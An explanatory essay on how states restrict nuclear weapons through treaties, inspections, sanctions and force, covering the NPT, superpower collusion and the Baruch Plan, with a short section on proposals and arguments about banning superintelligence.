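# When Societies Use Force to Restrict Dangerous Technologies: The Case of Nuclear Weapons

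## What the world restricts about nuclear weapons, and what counts as coercion

Nuclear weapons are bombs and warheads that get their explosive energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States built and used the first ones in 1945. Eight other states have them today: Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Nearly every other state has promised not to acquire any.

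The world restricts nuclear weapons without banning them for everyone. A restriction is any rule that limits who may develop, hold, test, trade or use a technology, and a ban is a restriction that forbids an activity outright to everyone it covers. Some states want a ban on the weapons themselves, and in 2017 they adopted one, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), 101 states have signed or joined it, more than half the world's total. The treaty binds only the states that join it, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed or joined.

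### Acquiring, transferring, testing, using

The main rule against acquiring nuclear weapons is in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT (proliferation is the spread of the weapons to states that did not have them). The treaty has 191 parties, according to RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025), a commentary by the former US ambassador William Courtney. It bars all of them from acquiring nuclear weapons except the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never signed, and North Korea joined but withdrew in 2003, according to Mint's *Middle East conflict*. India, Pakistan and Israel therefore did not violate the NPT when they acquired nuclear weapons.

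Rules on transfer reach further. The five recognised states have promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any state outside their group build them. Every party to the treaty has also promised not to export nuclear material, or the specialised equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless international inspectors can monitor the material. The treaty counts India, Pakistan and Israel as non-nuclear-weapon states, whatever weapons they have, so this rule limits exports to them even though they never signed. Outside the treaty, the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group follow shared guidelines on nuclear exports, and a UN Security Council resolution has required states since 2004 to improve their export-control laws.

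States have almost stopped testing nuclear weapons, although the treaty that would ban all nuclear tests has never taken effect. A 1963 treaty forbids its parties to set off nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would also forbid underground tests. It has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*, from CTBTO, the body that prepares for the treaty's operation. It is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it and nine have not. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have only signed, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The same article reports that states have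 carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. That restraint may not last, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

Written rules restrict the use of nuclear weapons least of all. No article of the NPT limits it, though the preamble recalls the general duty under the UN Charter to refrain from the threat or use of force. Much of the restraint comes instead from fear of retaliation. Miller and Arbatov, in *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?*, trace this idea to a draft by the strategist Bernard Brodie in late 1945. He reasoned that no gain would be worth suffering a nuclear attack, so an aggressor will hold back if the victim can strike back in kind. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine Asterisk, also points to an unwritten taboo that developed as details from Hiroshima and Nagasaki became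 public and horrified leaders.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China are the five recognised states because they had done so by then, China little more than two years before the cutoff. India first tested in 1974, too late to qualify. A state's prudence and form of government play no part in the definition. Latecomers cannot easily move the date, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including each of the five.

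In Article II, all other parties promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. In Article III, they agree to safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations or laboratories into bombs. These safeguards must cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards.

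Two articles give the other states something in exchange. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so a state may run fuel plants that could also serve a weapons programme. Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, but it sets no deadline. The Soviet and American arsenals kept growing after the treaty entered into force in 1970, and peaked in 1986 at more than seventy thousand weapons by Miller and Arbatov's figures. They are far smaller now, but New START, the agreement that capped the two countries' strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes the exchange as a "grand bargain" in which other states stay unarmed if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament, and he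 thinks the nuclear-weapon states' conduct is undermining the treaty's legitimacy.

A party can also withdraw under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and state what the events are, but it judges for itself whether they are extraordinary enough. Iran may become the next state to use the clause. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026), the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the country's Supreme Leader, asked the authorities on 12 November 2026 to study withdrawal, after American and Israeli attacks. Iran was still a party then and officially maintained that it did not seek the bomb.

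### Who checks, and who can punish

A nuclear explosion needs a material in which each atom that splits can split others fast enough for the reaction to run away. In practice, that material is plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is less than one per cent uranium-235, so a bomb-maker must either enrich uranium in an industrial plant or produce plutonium in a reactor and separate it chemically.

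Robichaud calls these two materials the limiting factor for nuclear weapons. They are a chokepoint, an input that a forbidden project cannot do without, and inspectors can measure how much of them a country has. The IAEA calculated, for example, that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), an AFP report, gives 90 per cent as the enrichment level for a bomb and 3.67 per cent as the limit in Iran's 2015 agreement with other powers.

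The IAEA can inspect and report, but it has no army and cannot order sanctions on trade. Its inspectors' findings go to a Board of Governors made up of member states, and the Board decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. If it has, Article XII.C of the agency's statute requires the Board to report the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the article uses the word "shall", but the Board still has a good deal of discretion over which violations count and how long the report can wait.

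Any punishment through this channel comes from the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind all UN members and can authorise force. The NPT itself contains no penalties. A binding decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The permanent members are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep their nuclear weapons, and any of them can block measures against itself or a friendly state.

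The IAEA's Board has reported Iran to the Security Council twice, as Kelsey Davenport and Shaghayegh Chris Rostampour describe in Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). After the first report, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions. The Board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. This time Russia and China voted against, and Davenport and Rostampour think the Council is unlikely to act. The statute was the same as in 2006, but the permanent members were no longer willing to act together. The second report was also slow to reach the Council. ABP Live says it was postponed three times after the Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 over unexplained traces of uranium. (Davenport and Rostampour date the finding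 to June 2026 and say it concerned Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites.)

### Coercion and brute force

A government under sanctions can still choose to keep its centrifuges and endure the penalties, but it has much less choice if its enrichment plant is bombed. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, emphasized this difference in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and most scholars use his terms for it.

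Coercion means changing an actor's choice by threatening or inflicting harm, such as sanctions, arrest or attack. It takes two forms. Deterrence aims to keep the target from starting something, as when the prospect of retaliation keeps one nuclear power from bombing another. Compellence aims to make the target do something or stop what it is already doing, as when the United States pressed Taiwan in the 1970s to shut down a heavy-water reactor. Brute force, by contrast, removes the target's ability to act, whatever it chooses, as when Israeli aircraft partly destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

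Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. A state that deters can state its threat and wait, while a state that compels has to set some kind of deadline, and its target has to give way publicly. Both forms of coercion also need what later writers call assurance, a believable promise not to punish a target that complies. A target that expects to be punished either way has no reason to give in. Brute force needs no such promise because it does not depend on the target's consent.

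Real cases do not always fit one category. In the same decade, the United States pressed South Korea not to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. This could count as deterrence, since the plant did not yet exist, or as compellence, since South Korea had to abandon a plan. The label matters less than the fact that one act can be brute force towards its target and deterrence towards everyone watching. Courtney's RAND commentary makes this argument about the 2025 strikes on Iran, which may or may not stop Iran but may make other governments think a bomb is now harder to get. The argument is plausible but hard to check, because a programme that a government decides not to start leaves little trace.

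Alliances are harder to classify. Robichaud describes the guarantees that the United States and the Soviet Union gave their allies as transactional, because a state that wanted protection had to give up its nuclear ambitions. Offering protection to a state that has none looks like a reward, but threatening to withdraw protection that a state already depends on is coercion, even if nobody mentions sanctions or bombs, because losing it would leave the state less safe. Washington used this leverage on Taiwan and South Korea, which already depended on its protection. A signature on the NPT is therefore weak evidence that a state agreed freely, since some governments signed because they wanted the rule and others may have signed because a protector insisted.

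### How far the bomb spread

More than 30 states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, according to the journal article *Durable institution under fire?*, which draws on a 2017 count. Nine have them now. South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic and security assistance.

Around 1960, well-informed people expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they have. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that year that no country physically able to make the bomb had yet resisted doing so. Officials in Washington feared there would be as many as 25 nuclear states within five to fifteen years, and in March 1963 President Kennedy warned publicly that 15 to 25 states might obtain military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Kennedy was drawing on a secret study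 from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who named eight states that might have weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Robichaud quotes the study by way of the political scientist Peter Lavoy.

Two of the eight, China and Israel, had nuclear weapons by that date. India tested a year later, and South Africa built its weapons after that date and then scrapped them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

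The treaty does not explain the whole gap between Kennedy's 25 and today's nine, though. Kennedy was talking about capabilities, and he was not so far off, since Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries still keep some capacity to build a bomb as a hedge. The forecasters were wrong about what governments would do with that capacity. They assumed the barriers were technical, but most states that could have overcome them chose not to.

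Accounts differ on why most states decided not to acquire nuclear weapons. Robichaud holds that the great majority weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided the bomb wasn't worth having, and he suspects that the norm against acquiring it mattered more than the sanctions and air strikes used to enforce it. *Durable institution under fire?* gives more weight to the great powers, treating their inducement and coercion of allies, adversaries and nonaligned states as pivotal, and warns that the treaty's success may be a product of its times. The count of nine nuclear-armed states fits either account, because it doesn't distinguish states that never wanted a bomb from those that an ally talked out of one.

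Force was not always a practical option, even when a state might have wanted to use it. The United States could make Taiwan close a reactor, but it held back from military action against China, which first tested a nuclear device in 1964, and against India, which did so in 1974. Treaty texts and warhead counts do not show which unarmed states agree with the rule and would follow it without being monitored, and which follow it only because they fear how another state would respond if they broke it. Nor do they show why force is feasible against some governments but not others.

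## How consensus and coercion work together

Most states' reluctance and pressure from the great powers may both explain why so few states have the bomb. The great powers could perhaps press a few governments hard only because most others needed no pressure. Those other governments may have found it easier to hold back because the great powers were pressing the few.

Coercion can hurt the states that use it. A government that cuts off trade with a violator loses the trade too. Threatening an ally puts the alliance at risk, and bombing a reactor may start a war. An enforcing coalition, meaning the states able and willing to punish violations, can therefore act against only a few violators at once.

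Because of that limit, a government considering building a bomb has to expect the coalition's full attention if it would be the only violator, but it will probably escape punishment if thirty others are also breaking the rule. Threats therefore work only when few states want to break the rule and the rest comply for their own reasons.

Willing compliance is not enough either. Some governments want a bomb whatever others think, and if nobody stops them, their neighbours have a reason to reconsider their own restraint. Kaplow (2014) describes a bargain at the core of many agreements, in which each state holds back in exchange for the others doing the same. The more states depend on that exchange, he argues, the more an agreement's track record influences whether they comply. If holdouts go unpunished, some states that had complied willingly could stop. This step in the argument is the most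 open to doubt, because it depends on how governments react to another state's bomb.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that any state gains 3 from getting a bomb and loses 10 if the coalition punishes it, and that the coalition can punish five states at a time. If there are *n* violators, where *n* is at least five, and the coalition picks its targets at random, each violator faces a 5/*n* chance of punishment and an expected loss from punishment of 50/*n*.

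| Violators | Chance of punishment | Expected loss | Value of the bomb minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 10.0 | −7.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| 16 | 31% | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| 17 | 29% | 2.9 | +0.1 |
| 25 | 20% | 2.0 | +1.0 |

With 16 potential violators, each expects to lose 3.1 for a gain of 3, so the threat deters them. With 17, each expects to lose only 2.9, so the threat fails to deter any of them, including the 16 that would otherwise have complied.

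So whether the threat works depends largely on how many states would want a bomb if they could get away with it. If there are 16 or fewer, the threat deters every one of them, even if each expects all the others to violate. If there are 17 or more, two outcomes are stable. One is that nobody violates, since a state that broke the rule alone would lose 10 to gain 3. The other is that all of them violate, since none would gain by stopping. Which outcome occurs depends on what the states expect of one another.

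Determined holdouts reduce the number of other states that the coalition can deter. Suppose three governments want the bomb even at a certain loss of 10, and the coalition has to keep three of its five punishments on them permanently. The remaining two can deter only six other states, because spreading them over seven violators gives each an expected loss of just 2.9. A rise in the bomb's value has a similar effect. If a rival's bomb raises the value of a state's own bomb to 4, five punishments can deter only 12 states instead of 16.

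The example assumes that the coalition sees every violation, which is hard where inspections would expose a state's military secrets. It also assumes random punishment, though a coalition could do better. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* summarises the crime-policy scholar Mark Kleiman's argument that police who cannot arrest everyone should warn potential offenders and then punish a few severely. The coalition could similarly publish a list of states and promise to punish violators in that order. The first five would comply because their punishment would be certain, leaving the coalition able to punish the next five, and so on down the list. The ability to punish five states could then deter any number, provided none was determined to violate anyway. But the coalition's members would have to agree on the order, and everyone would have to believe that they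 would punish a friend as readily as an enemy. The United States and the Soviet Union would have struggled to meet either condition.

### Superpower collusion

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to combine two older explanations of the NPT. In one, the treaty is a cartel through which the superpowers imposed an unequal rule on everyone else, and in the other it is a grand bargain in which unarmed states gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. Coe and Vaynman think each explanation is incomplete. In their model, nonproliferation can be widespread only if the superpowers collude to coerce some states, as a cartel would, but this coercion is feasible only if most states comply voluntarily under the bargain.

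According to Coe and Vaynman, most states preferred giving up their own nuclear option to living in a world full of nuclear powers. A few "spoilers" wanted the bomb regardless of the wider consequences, and the United States and the Soviet Union had to police them. The superpowers had to act together partly to share the burden. Each also had to be sure that the other would not exploit its efforts, for instance by befriending a state the first had just punished. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states.

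Coe and Vaynman also try to explain why the treaty came so late. Gibbons (2021) notes that Ireland and then other states had been calling for one since the 1950s, but the superpowers began drafting it only in the mid-1960s. For several years, then, these states wanted a rule but had nobody to enforce it. Coe and Vaynman argue that each superpower still saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. Both changed their minds after trouble with allies that had gone nuclear (France in NATO and China in the communist bloc), and became more willing to take on the burden of enforcement.

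Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from the negotiation of the NPT and from a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. The superpowers coordinated their responses to suspicious nuclear activity and pressed states without nuclear weapons to accept the treaty, and neither tried to assist or reassure states that were seeking a bomb. Coe and Vaynman report that these reactions support the theory's predictions.

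This is good evidence that the superpowers colluded, but weaker evidence of how much proliferation they prevented. Coe and Vaynman conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime reduced proliferation substantially. They present this as an implication of the theory. A record of reactions cannot directly show how many states would have built bombs if nobody had reacted.

### What historians dispute

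Four scholars discussed the article in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), and the historian Leopoldo Nuti was the most critical. He doubts that unruly allies were the main reason the superpowers changed course. In his view, the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States forced both sides to stabilise Europe, and Moscow worried mainly about West Germany all along. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat had said the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. West Germany had already signed the treaty when India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Moscow refrained from criticising the test.

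Nuti also objects that the model divides the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states and leaves out cases in between, such as governments that keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. The model cannot easily explain why a superpower opposed a country's programme in one decade and overlooked it in another. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another historian in the forum, asks how earlier cooperation between the superpowers fits the model, since they had helped create the IAEA by 1957 and agreed a partial test ban in 1963.

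These objections weaken the account of the treaty's origins more than the logic of enforcement. A spoiler that both superpowers refuse to help is in the same position whether the superpowers fear their own allies or a German bomb. Nuti's point about priorities is more damaging. He concludes that both superpowers could pursue nonproliferation only when nothing more urgent was going on. Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said as much about Pakistan's programme: "we will now set that aside for the time being". So although the worked example assumes that a coalition can punish a fixed number of violators, that number falls in a crisis, and a would-be violator that the enforcers need for something else may only have to wait for one.

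Historians have also questioned the grand bargain. In Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015), Eliza Gheorghe reports Dane Swango's argument that the United States conceded little by accepting the article on peaceful nuclear technology, because the article continued existing US policy on nuclear assistance. Francis Gavin doubts that either superpower took its promises on technology or disarmament very seriously. If Swango and Gavin are right, the unarmed states got much less than the treaty's text suggests, and most must have had other reasons to comply, such as not wanting their neighbours to arm. The argument about enforcement still holds, because it requires states to comply willingly, whatever their reasons. But states that comply to keep their neighbours from arming may stop if those neighbours stop complying.

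Julia Macdonald, a political scientist, asks in the review forum what will happen to the regime without two superpowers to run it, and whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The signs since then are not encouraging. Bell (2023) argues that the United States will have to "pay more" for deals with potential proliferators as the foundations of its policy weaken. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the whole system. Russia's and China's votes against reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 are consistent with that warning.

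Consensus has weakened too. According to the think tank BASIC, the NPT's 2026 review conference collapsed after four drafts of a final document, largely because the parties could not agree on what to say about Iran. BASIC also warns that states increasingly read the treaty's obligations as separable, although each was supposed to support the others. There is still no tenth nuclear-armed state, but the theory gives less reason for confidence than it did in 1970.

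### From self-restraint to force

In *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation*, the political scientist Etel Solingen (1995) distinguishes formal commitment, such as ratifying the NPT, from effective commitment, and remarks that "Iraq is no Costa Rica". Both countries had joined the treaty, but Iraq pursued the bomb anyway. They belong at opposite ends of a scale from self-restraint, through bargains and threats, to force.

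Brazil is closer to Costa Rica's end, but not at it. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, who said that building a bomb "would be stupid. We have no threats." But Brazil's 1975 nuclear deal with West Germany had worried the United States, and the Carter administration pressed Bonn to cancel it. Tatiana Coutto, whose work Gheorghe reviews in *Forum, No. 8*, explains Brazil's restraint partly by the trust it built with Argentina, its regional rival, while both were outside the NPT. The two countries made this bargain without a superpower to enforce it.

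Protection by an ally comes next. An essay in the journal American Affairs cites Spain and Japan as countries that could build nuclear weapons but are content to rely on American ones. It also says Vietnam held back to avoid upsetting China, which is close to deterrence even if China never made a threat. Taiwan and South Korea are closer to coercion, since Washington pressed both to give up specific plants.

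Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 are at the far end of the scale. In both cases, attackers tried to destroy the means of making a bomb. A country can also move along the scale, as Iran did after accepting limits on enrichment in 2015.

### Did most states ever want the bomb?

If most states never wanted nuclear weapons, coercion may explain very little of their restraint. In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, Solingen (1994) studied "fence-sitters", countries undecided between building a bomb and renouncing it, on the Korean Peninsula and in South Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. She found that coalitions that favoured opening the economy were more likely to accept regional nuclear restrictions than inward-looking, nationalist or religious-radical ones. Her later book *Nuclear Logics* develops this idea, and *Author's Response* restates it. Leaders who hope to stay in power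 through trade and growth have more reason to avoid the economic, political and reputational costs of a bomb than leaders who reject the world economy.

Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, looks at individual leaders instead. He argues that the consequences of building a bomb are so uncertain that few leaders want to do it. Those who do tend to fear a foreign rival intensely and take great pride in their own nation's strength, and such leaders seldom come to power.

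East Asia gives this view some support. East Asia Forum's *What explains nuclear choices in East Asia* (2017) points out that even nationalist leaders in Japan, including Shinzo Abe, kept the country without nuclear weapons while North Korea crossed one nuclear threshold after another and China grew far stronger. Many observers had predicted that Japan would build its own bomb in response. So a holdout that goes unpunished or undeterred does not automatically lead its neighbours to seek nuclear weapons. But Japan had American protection throughout, so its restraint does not show what it would have done alone.

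Solingen's explanation also gives coercion a larger role than it first appears to. A government that wants foreign trade fears the consequences of building a bomb partly because other governments will punish it. In the worked example, such a government might lose 10 from punishment, while one that has already cut itself off might lose only 2 and so would build a bomb worth 3 even if punishment were certain. Domestic politics would then explain which governments a threat can deter, but some of those governments might have gone ahead without the threat. Sanctions may even have worked best on governments that gave up before anyone imposed them, which makes those successes easy to miss.

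Judging by the numbers, consensus and coercion seem to restrain mainly different groups of states, though this is not proof. The great majority of the world's states never explored a bomb, and Solingen and Hymans probably explain their restraint better than coercion does. Coercion may explain more about the twenty or so states that explored a bomb and stopped. The number of states in this second group would also matter most to an enforcing coalition.

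It is hard to know whether most countries would still willingly forgo nuclear weapons if enforcement ended. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations calls the regime "a voluntary act of concerted national self-restriction" but argues that countries feel safe in it largely because the United States uses its power to police the wider system. If so, even countries that comply without being coerced depend on coercion. Solingen's and Hymans's explanations imply that many would hold back without enforcement, at least while their domestic politics stayed the same. The nuclear order has never existed without an enforcer, so there is only indirect evidence on this question.

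### Willing enforcers and lawful force

The people in an enforcing coalition may refuse to act. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes this argument about superintelligence, AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Any ban on developing it would rely on police officers and soldiers to use force against people with strong reasons to resist, and he thinks they will do so only if they already believe the ban is morally right. He therefore wants society to stigmatise the work before governments try to forbid it, much as public revulsion helped rules against chemical and biological weapons last.

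Miller probably overstates this. Police enforce many rules they do not feel strongly about, because it is their job, and the superpowers enforced the NPT more out of self-interest than conviction. His claim is more plausible where enforcement is dangerous or the target has public sympathy. The public may also turn against campaigners who call developers evil before most people see anything wrong with the developers' work.

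Moral conviction also raises the question of who may act on it. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky responded with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and explains why he wants states to ban it, by force if necessary, but opposes private violence. He supports the kind of force that backs tax law, which comes from a few known sources and follows rules people can learn, so anyone can avoid it by complying. He would extend this to states, including airstrikes on an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed, and wants governments to announce the threat plainly so that nobody provokes it by mistake.

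He argues that private violence would be useless as well as wrong. If an attacker stopped one researcher, someone else would make a different discovery a few months later, and the field would keep advancing. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it had planned to use. Slowing the field slightly would only delay the disaster slightly, so only a rule that applies everywhere would work, and no private attacker can impose one. He adds that violence makes the public less sympathetic to a movement. As a precedent, he cites people who feared nuclear war in the 1940s. They formed a coalition and built a system to slow the spread of the bomb, without a world dictatorship. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines, which would have solved nothing.

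One commenter on the essay agrees that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denies that states always act predictably and that private persons who use force are always vigilantes. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought a king who was breaking the rules himself, and governments today sometimes use force capriciously. Another commenter doubts the evidence that violent movements fail, because successful ones tend to conceal or justify their violence afterwards. Neither objection justifies the attack on Altman's house. Yudkowsky's strongest argument is that such an attack leaves the rest of the industry running, which is true whether or not political violence usually fails.

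The first objection does apply to nuclear weapons, where state force has often fallen short of Yudkowsky's standard. Israel attacked Osirak without the Security Council's authorisation. The Council punished Iran after the IAEA's first report and will probably not do so after the second. A government can learn from the NPT what the treaty forbids, but to predict the punishment it has to know which states would support it.

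## How perceived danger leads to restriction

States make sacrifices to restrict a technology only if they think it is dangerous. People can disagree about how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is, and they may have seen the harm happen or know of it only as a forecast. When a weapon threatens everyone alike, states have a reason to restrict it together, but when it mainly threatens one state's position against its rivals, that state has a reason to build the weapon itself or to deny it only to others.

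### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State set up a committee to work out how the world might control atomic energy. It was led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its consultants. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the consultants did not believe that inspections would be enough, so they proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use. Countries could keep power stations and laboratories under its licence. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over control in stages, giving up its bombs last.

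Nobody proposed anything as intrusive for other weapons in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the report's reception largely to many people's fear that the next major war would wipe out cities, and to a sense after two world wars that ordinary politics had failed.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied more on transparency and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan at the UN, thought this too weak. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no veto should protect a violator. He worried that a state that seized one of the proposed international authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, and that the Security Council could spend much of that time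 arguing. He also said that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb."

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium and its facilities while the Americans were still making bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before they knew what the Soviet Union was building. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records a later Soviet offer to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time, but the two sides never agreed on terms.

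Much of the public argument was about the veto. Time reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause on it "unrealistic". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, thought the clause was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. That seems right for a violation by the Soviet Union or the United States, but less clearly so for a smaller violator with a friend on the Council, as Iran was by September 2026.

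The UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946. Ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention amounted to a veto, because the plan was useless without the Soviet Union. According to a history from OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the Soviet Union said it objected because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. By early 1947 the plan had effectively failed.

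### Why Hiroshima was not enough

Hiroshima had shown what one bomb could do to a city, but an arms race between two nuclear powers, which the plan was meant to prevent, was still a forecast in 1946. Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Most policymakers were less worried. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and precision industry, and compared the two countries to an oxcart and an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about five years after Bush and Conant's warning.

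American officials also had uses for the bomb. It could make up for the small postwar army in Europe, and many of them thought it gave the United States leverage in negotiations. Its destructive power was therefore a reason both to fear it and to keep it, so greater fear would not necessarily have led them to give it up.

Stalin seems to have been even less frightened. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he did not appear to fear the bomb's effects or an arms race, and thought he could catch up. The Soviet papers in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the evidence is thinner on the Soviet side than on the American side, but it suggests that Stalin was bothered by the American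 monopoly on the bomb, which a Soviet bomb would end. The Americans reacted in much the same way to the Soviet test of 1949, which spurred them to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any single change would have saved the plan. The things they think might have made a difference include leaders "radically more concerned about the nuclear arms race", a Soviet Union content with junior status, and a United States able to stop the Soviet programme by force, but they call these distant counterfactuals. Writing with AI in mind, they point out that a future technology may not cause visceral harm before governments have to decide how to control it.

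### Cuba, China and India

Later shocks had more effect. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and over thirteen days Kennedy and Khrushchev, who already knew that nuclear war was possible, nearly stumbled into one. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they signed the partial test ban, after almost five years of fruitless talks. Radioactive fallout was another cause. It had been alarming the public since the 1950s, and it fell on the testing countries as well as everyone else.

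Latin American governments had no nuclear weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to a nuclear war close to them. They went further than the superpowers in restricting the weapons. Five presidents called for a regional ban in April 1963, and the region's governments opened a treaty for signature in 1967. The superpowers continued to test underground, and the Soviet Union built hundreds more long-range missiles, partly to avoid facing another crisis from a weaker position.

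China's test on 16 October 1964 alarmed Washington because China was poor and had lost Soviet help years earlier, which suggested that many other countries could build nuclear weapons too. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to review American policy. Some officials were open to letting friendly states such as India or Japan have nuclear weapons to balance China. The committee rejected this in January 1965. It recommended a much greater effort to stop nuclear weapons spreading to any country, including friendly ones, and a treaty to that end, even if this harmed plans for a shared NATO nuclear force. It cited both the danger of nuclear war and American self-interest, since the United States would lose influence in a world with many nuclear powers.

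Johnson did not adopt the report immediately. His Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, disliked it, and the administration kept it secret. But the United States presented a draft treaty in August 1965 and abandoned the shared NATO force over the following year or so, which removed a major Soviet objection. How much of this was due to China is uncertain. The timing also fits Nuti's account, in which Moscow cared mainly about West Germany. Still, British and French tests in 1952 and 1960 were also evidence that the bomb was spreading, but they were conducted by allies and prompted no comparable American review.

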